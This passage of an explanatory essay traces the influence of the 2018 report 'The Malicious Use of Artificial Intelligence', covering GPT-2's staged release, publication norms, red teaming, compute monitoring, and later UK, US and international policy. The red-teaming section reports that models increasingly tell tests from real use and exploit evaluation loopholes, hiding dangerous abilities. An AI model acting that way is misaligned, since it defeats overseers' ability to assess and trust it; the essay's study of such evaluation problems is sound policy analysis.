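When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI decided to publish partly because of a survey by partners at Cornell University, in which people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10).

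The lack of recorded misuse doesn't show that staged release worked. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to interest criminals, or they may have used it unnoticed. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved. With no sign of harm, the experiment was a poor test of whether delay prevents it, but it did show that a laboratory could delay a release, learn something in the meantime and then publish.

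### When publication helps attackers more

Arguments for releasing GPT-2 relied heavily on comparisons with computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by saying such models were harmless. He later published a Salesforce model in full, arguing that researchers needed access because it was dangerous, as they do in security research. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that partial secrecy was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

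Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether this reasoning carries over to AI, and compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where people are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. The zone depends on what researchers publish. Code mostly helps weaker attackers, whereas a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

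This helps to explain the disagreement over GPT-2. A government with $100,000 and competent engineers was above the zone, so withholding the trained model hardly affected it, as Howard had seen. A small spam operation might have been inside the zone, and OpenAI's policy made sense only as protection against groups like that.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They reject the common defense that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every laboratory could use that excuse.

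Publishing research helps defenders only if they can act on it. Openness suits software because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Knowing how to enrich uranium helps a country build a bomb but does little to help its neighbours defend against one.

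Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often closer to the locks, because it imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. Someone who clones a chief executive's voice relies on people recognising each other by voice, and nobody can send out a fix for that. Detection is of limited help, since attackers can train their systems against a published detector, and checking every phone call would require mass surveillance. The most likely defenders, such as Facebook, also employ many AI researchers and might well make the same discoveries unaided.

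EFF had noticed the same difference from computer security but drawn the opposite conclusion. It argued that if the vulnerability lies in society, then society has to be informed, and that waiting only lets powerful institutions get ahead. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a warning is of limited use to people who can't act on it, and that constant suspicion may make them distrust true information too. Both arguments can be right, because a laboratory can describe a danger in detail without releasing the trained model. That favours something like OpenAI's February policy, with the fuller risk assessment and academic access that EFF wanted.

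Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication probably does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They made no measurements, and they left out the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm.

### Restricted access and open models in 2026

Developers have since restricted much stronger systems. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It had them use the model to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. This resembles the 2018 report's idea of sharing among trusted parties. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

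Anyone can download capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The best are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months, though American and European companies release them too. When someone runs such a model privately, no provider can limit how fast they use it or cut off their access.

If open models stay this far behind, restricting a capability delays attackers' access to it by months. How much that helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. The organisations in Project Glasswing can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have equally good tools. The same delay would help less against cloned voices, because most people would still trust a familiar voice on the telephone afterwards.

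## The four recommendations and their influence on policy

Restricting access to research was one idea in a longer list. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* put four general recommendations ahead of it:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and reduce malicious uses of AI.
- AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and contact the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
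- The AI community should look for good practice in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import what fits.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, national security experts, businesses that use AI, ethicists and the general public.

The advice to policymakers and researchers responds to a problem that participants raised at the Oxford workshop. Policymakers lacked deep technical understanding and so might write bad rules. The authors' example was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was hard to apply to machine learning. Researchers, meanwhile, were reluctant to discuss misuse because they feared it would harm their field's reputation and funding or lead to premature regulation. The authors thought this silence left policymakers less informed and led to worse rules, which gave researchers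 another reason to keep quiet.

The report advises policymakers to avoid measures that impede research unless those measures are "likely to bring commensurate benefits". It doesn't explain who should judge this or how. The benefit of preventing a rare disaster is hard to demonstrate, so a strict reading of this condition would rule out most precautions.

### The research agenda

The more concrete ideas appear in a research agenda, mostly as questions. One is whether flaws in AI systems need their own version of the responsible disclosure that computer security researchers practise, perhaps with cash rewards. The authors thought it was unclear what "patching" a trained system would mean. They also saw little point in keeping each new flaw private if everyone should presume that AI systems are vulnerable until proven secure.

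Another idea was secure hardware. A chip might block the copying of a trained model unless the original was deleted, which would let somebody control how many copies existed. Tamper-proof chips, which would stop working if anyone interfered with them, might also let an organisation commit credibly to running a system safely. But secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and a dishonest manufacturer could build in a weakness.

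*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is vaguer about measures aimed at people. It favours ethics training for AI developers but notes that no long-term research had measured how such training affects their later decisions, and that engineers in other fields sometimes treat it as a formality. On whistleblower protection, the authors ask only how well it has worked elsewhere. They also ask whether governments should hold developers liable for malicious use of their technology or explicitly exempt them, but do not take a position.

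Two other items, red teaming and the monitoring of computing power, have since gone furthest into law.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. It was the only practice that workshop participants singled out as clearly valuable. The report called for developers to use it extensively, above all on critical systems. Many papers had shown in theory how to fool machine-learning programs, but systematic testing of real AI products had only just begun.

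Leading developers now routinely use red teaming. OpenAI had more than 50 outside specialists probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The term has widened to include testing a model's abilities, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, as well as looking for ways around its defences.

Governments then began to require such tests. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the US government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially.

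The British government does some testing itself. In a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), it announced that its AI Security Institute would set up a criminal misuse team. The institute works with government specialists in serious crime and examines how AI could "accelerate, automate, and scale crime attempts" against more targets. This is close to the 2018 report's argument about scale. It also fits fairly directly with the recommendation that policymakers work with technical researchers, since the government employs the researchers.

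The 2018 report asked whether red teams could find most serious vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they can, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Red teams still provide useful evidence when they find a danger, but finding none is less reassuring if a model may behave differently in tests.

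### Monitoring computing power

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" raised the possibility of tracking the inputs to AI, most obviously computing hardware, as inspectors track fissile material and chemical plants to enforce arms agreements. No major public effort to do so existed at the time. A public or semi-public database could show who was likely to have strong offensive and defensive capabilities, and would be useful if governments ever wanted to limit how people used the hardware. The report also noted a danger that publishing the figures would encourage a wasteful race to own the most hardware.

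Executive Order 14110 came close to this idea. It required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order.

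The 2018 report's idea was to map hardware. The EU also counts computing power, but uses it to list powerful models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission.

Tracking the hardware has probably become easier. The 2018 authors wondered whether a survey would have to include video game consoles, which then made up a large share of the world's computing power. Training the largest models now takes enormous data centres, which would be hard to hide. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips, and they expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity.

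It is less clear that the information would help against misuse. A count of training operations identifies the companies that build the most powerful models, but a criminal needs very little computing power to use a finished model, as the cheap phishing emails at the German university showed. The thresholds may also become a less reliable measure of a model's ability, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training. Governments can use monitoring to decide which developers to question, but someone still has to detect the misuse.

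### Criticism and the authors' reply

Press criticism in 2018 focused on secrecy and mostly did not discuss the four recommendations. The analyst Jon Collins complained that the report said little about how likely the attacks were. His complaint does apply to the recommendations, because setting priorities among them requires some idea of which attacks are most probable.

A more basic objection is that the recommendations are too general to act on or check. They set no deadlines, name no responsible body and propose no budget. A government that held one meeting a year with AI researchers could claim to be collaborating closely, and no one could prove that a laboratory had failed to take dual use "seriously". The report is also inconsistent about what it recommends. Near the end, it restates the recommendations as experiments with openness, learning from other sciences, discussions among many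 groups and research on defences, but omits the advice to policymakers.

The authors also came from a narrow range of institutions. Of the 26, seven gave the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation, four the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and three OpenAI, so three organisations supplied more than half. All 14 institutions were British or American. Staff from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind attended the workshop but were not among the authors, although the authors expected big technology companies to protect most of the public. None of the 36 listed participants listed a government employer, although the report's first recommendation is addressed to policymakers. The call for a wider range of participants suggests that the authors knew about this weakness.

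"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" addresses the charge of vagueness. Because the work was exploratory, the report aimed to draw attention to ideas that deserved more study, and avoided "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable". Some of the publicity was more ambitious, such as a University of Cambridge (2018) web page that called the report "a clarion call for governments and corporations worldwide".

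The reply is fair about detailed legislation, since a law aimed at the systems of 2018 would have become outdated. It is less convincing about the recommendations, because a proposal can be both simple and checkable. A House of Lords committee made such a proposal two months later.

### The House of Lords committee

Citations of the 2018 report are good evidence of its influence. Work by the same people is weaker evidence, because they might have done it anyway, and mere resemblance to the report is weaker still. The clearest case of direct borrowing is in research, where *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* took its definition of malicious use from the report, while the links to policy are less direct.

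Belfield wrote that the report "featured" in *AI in the UK*, which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published in April 2018. On criminal misuse, the committee relied on evidence from people connected with the report and did not cite the report itself. It took its account of automated spear phishing from written evidence by the Future of Humanity Institute. When members visited Cambridge, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had co-organised the Oxford workshop, told them that around 1% of AI research carried such a high risk of misuse that it should not be published. The committee also used the same Black Hat survey as the report, but wrote that 62% of attendees thought hackers were already using machine learning, whereas in the report they expected this to happen within a year. This suggests that the committee did not copy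 the figure from the report.

The committee's main proposal on misuse closely resembles the advice that researchers should take dual use seriously, but makes doing so a condition of funding. Applicants for AI research grants would have to show awareness of how others might misuse their work and list steps to prevent it. One witness, Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, had preferred principles and guidelines to definitive rules.

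The UK Government replied in June 2018 that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, agreed with the proposal. But the funder said its existing ethics checks would cover AI, so the agreement created no new requirement. The committee had also been surprised that an interim government cybersecurity strategy mentioned the opportunities of AI but none of its risks. The government promised to consider both in the final version.

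### The American guidelines on misuse

The US government's closest counterpart to the 2018 report is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The document arose directly from Executive Order 14110, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, so its link to the 2018 report is a resemblance. Both treat AI as dual-use, aim to anticipate deliberate harm and recommend testing for it.

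The institute published a first draft in July 2024. The draft asked developers to anticipate misuse, guard against theft of their models, measure the risk and manage it before release, according to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). Possible safeguards included filtering the training data and limiting access to some of a model's capabilities. Some of the comments on the draft came from successors to the 2018 group. Schuett, Williams and colleagues responded in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford in 2018 under Allan Dafoe. None of the response's five signatories had worked on the 2018 report.

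A second draft followed on 15 January 2025. NIST said the draft took account of feedback from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on evaluating models. Five days later Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted it. No final version seems to have appeared, and one would be voluntary in any case. In an update dated March 2026, Werner still described the guide as a current initiative, but only as of August 2025.

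The draft uses "dual-use" more narrowly than the 2018 report did. In 2018 the term described AI as a whole, from face recognition to drone navigation. The executive order applied it to a class of large general-purpose models that could, for example, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. The draft also has a narrower audience. The 2018 report addressed policymakers, researchers and society at large, while the draft is chiefly for the "initial developer", the term TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) uses for the organisation that first builds a model.

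This shift makes the advice much easier to check, since an outsider can ask whether a particular company tested a particular model before releasing it. It also suits a time when a few companies make models that people use for a wide range of tasks. But it does little about a government that builds its own surveillance system, or someone who modifies an open-weight model after its release.

### The International AI Safety Reports

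The expert reviews that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit still include malicious use as a category. The table compares what that category covers with the domains in the 2018 report.

| 2018 report | 2025 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Digital: hacking | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Digital: impersonation and fraud | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
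| Physical: drones and robots | No category | No category |
| Political: propaganda | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Political: surveillance | No category | No category |
| No biological attack listed | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |

Most of the differences are due to scope. The reviews cover only general-purpose AI, so they leave out a drone with a face-recognition program. The omission of surveillance is more serious, because the 2018 report's political forecast was most accurate on that subject. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covered privacy separately, under systemic risks, but the 2026 edition dropped the subject when it narrowed its focus to emerging risks.

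The reviews focus more on evidence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and acknowledges that some of the dangers it covers may not currently be serious. This partly answers Collins's complaint.

The reviews recommend no specific policies and so impose no duties on developers, but they do track the commitments developers have made. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They note that most such measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make them legal requirements.

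The 2018 report has a direct but modest link to the later reviews through shared contributors. Ben Garfinkel, one of the 2018 authors, helped write the 2025 review. He, Brundage, Dafoe, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner were five of the more than 70 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition.

### Where the authors went

Several authors of the report later held posts from which they could carry out its recommendations. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei became its chief executive. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, and Toner sat on its board from 2021 to 2023. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind to work on AI governance, Gregory Allen directed strategy at the US Defense Department's AI centre, and Hyrum Anderson helped organise Microsoft's AI red team. But many of them held the views expressed in the report before 2018, so their later decisions are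 weak evidence of its influence.
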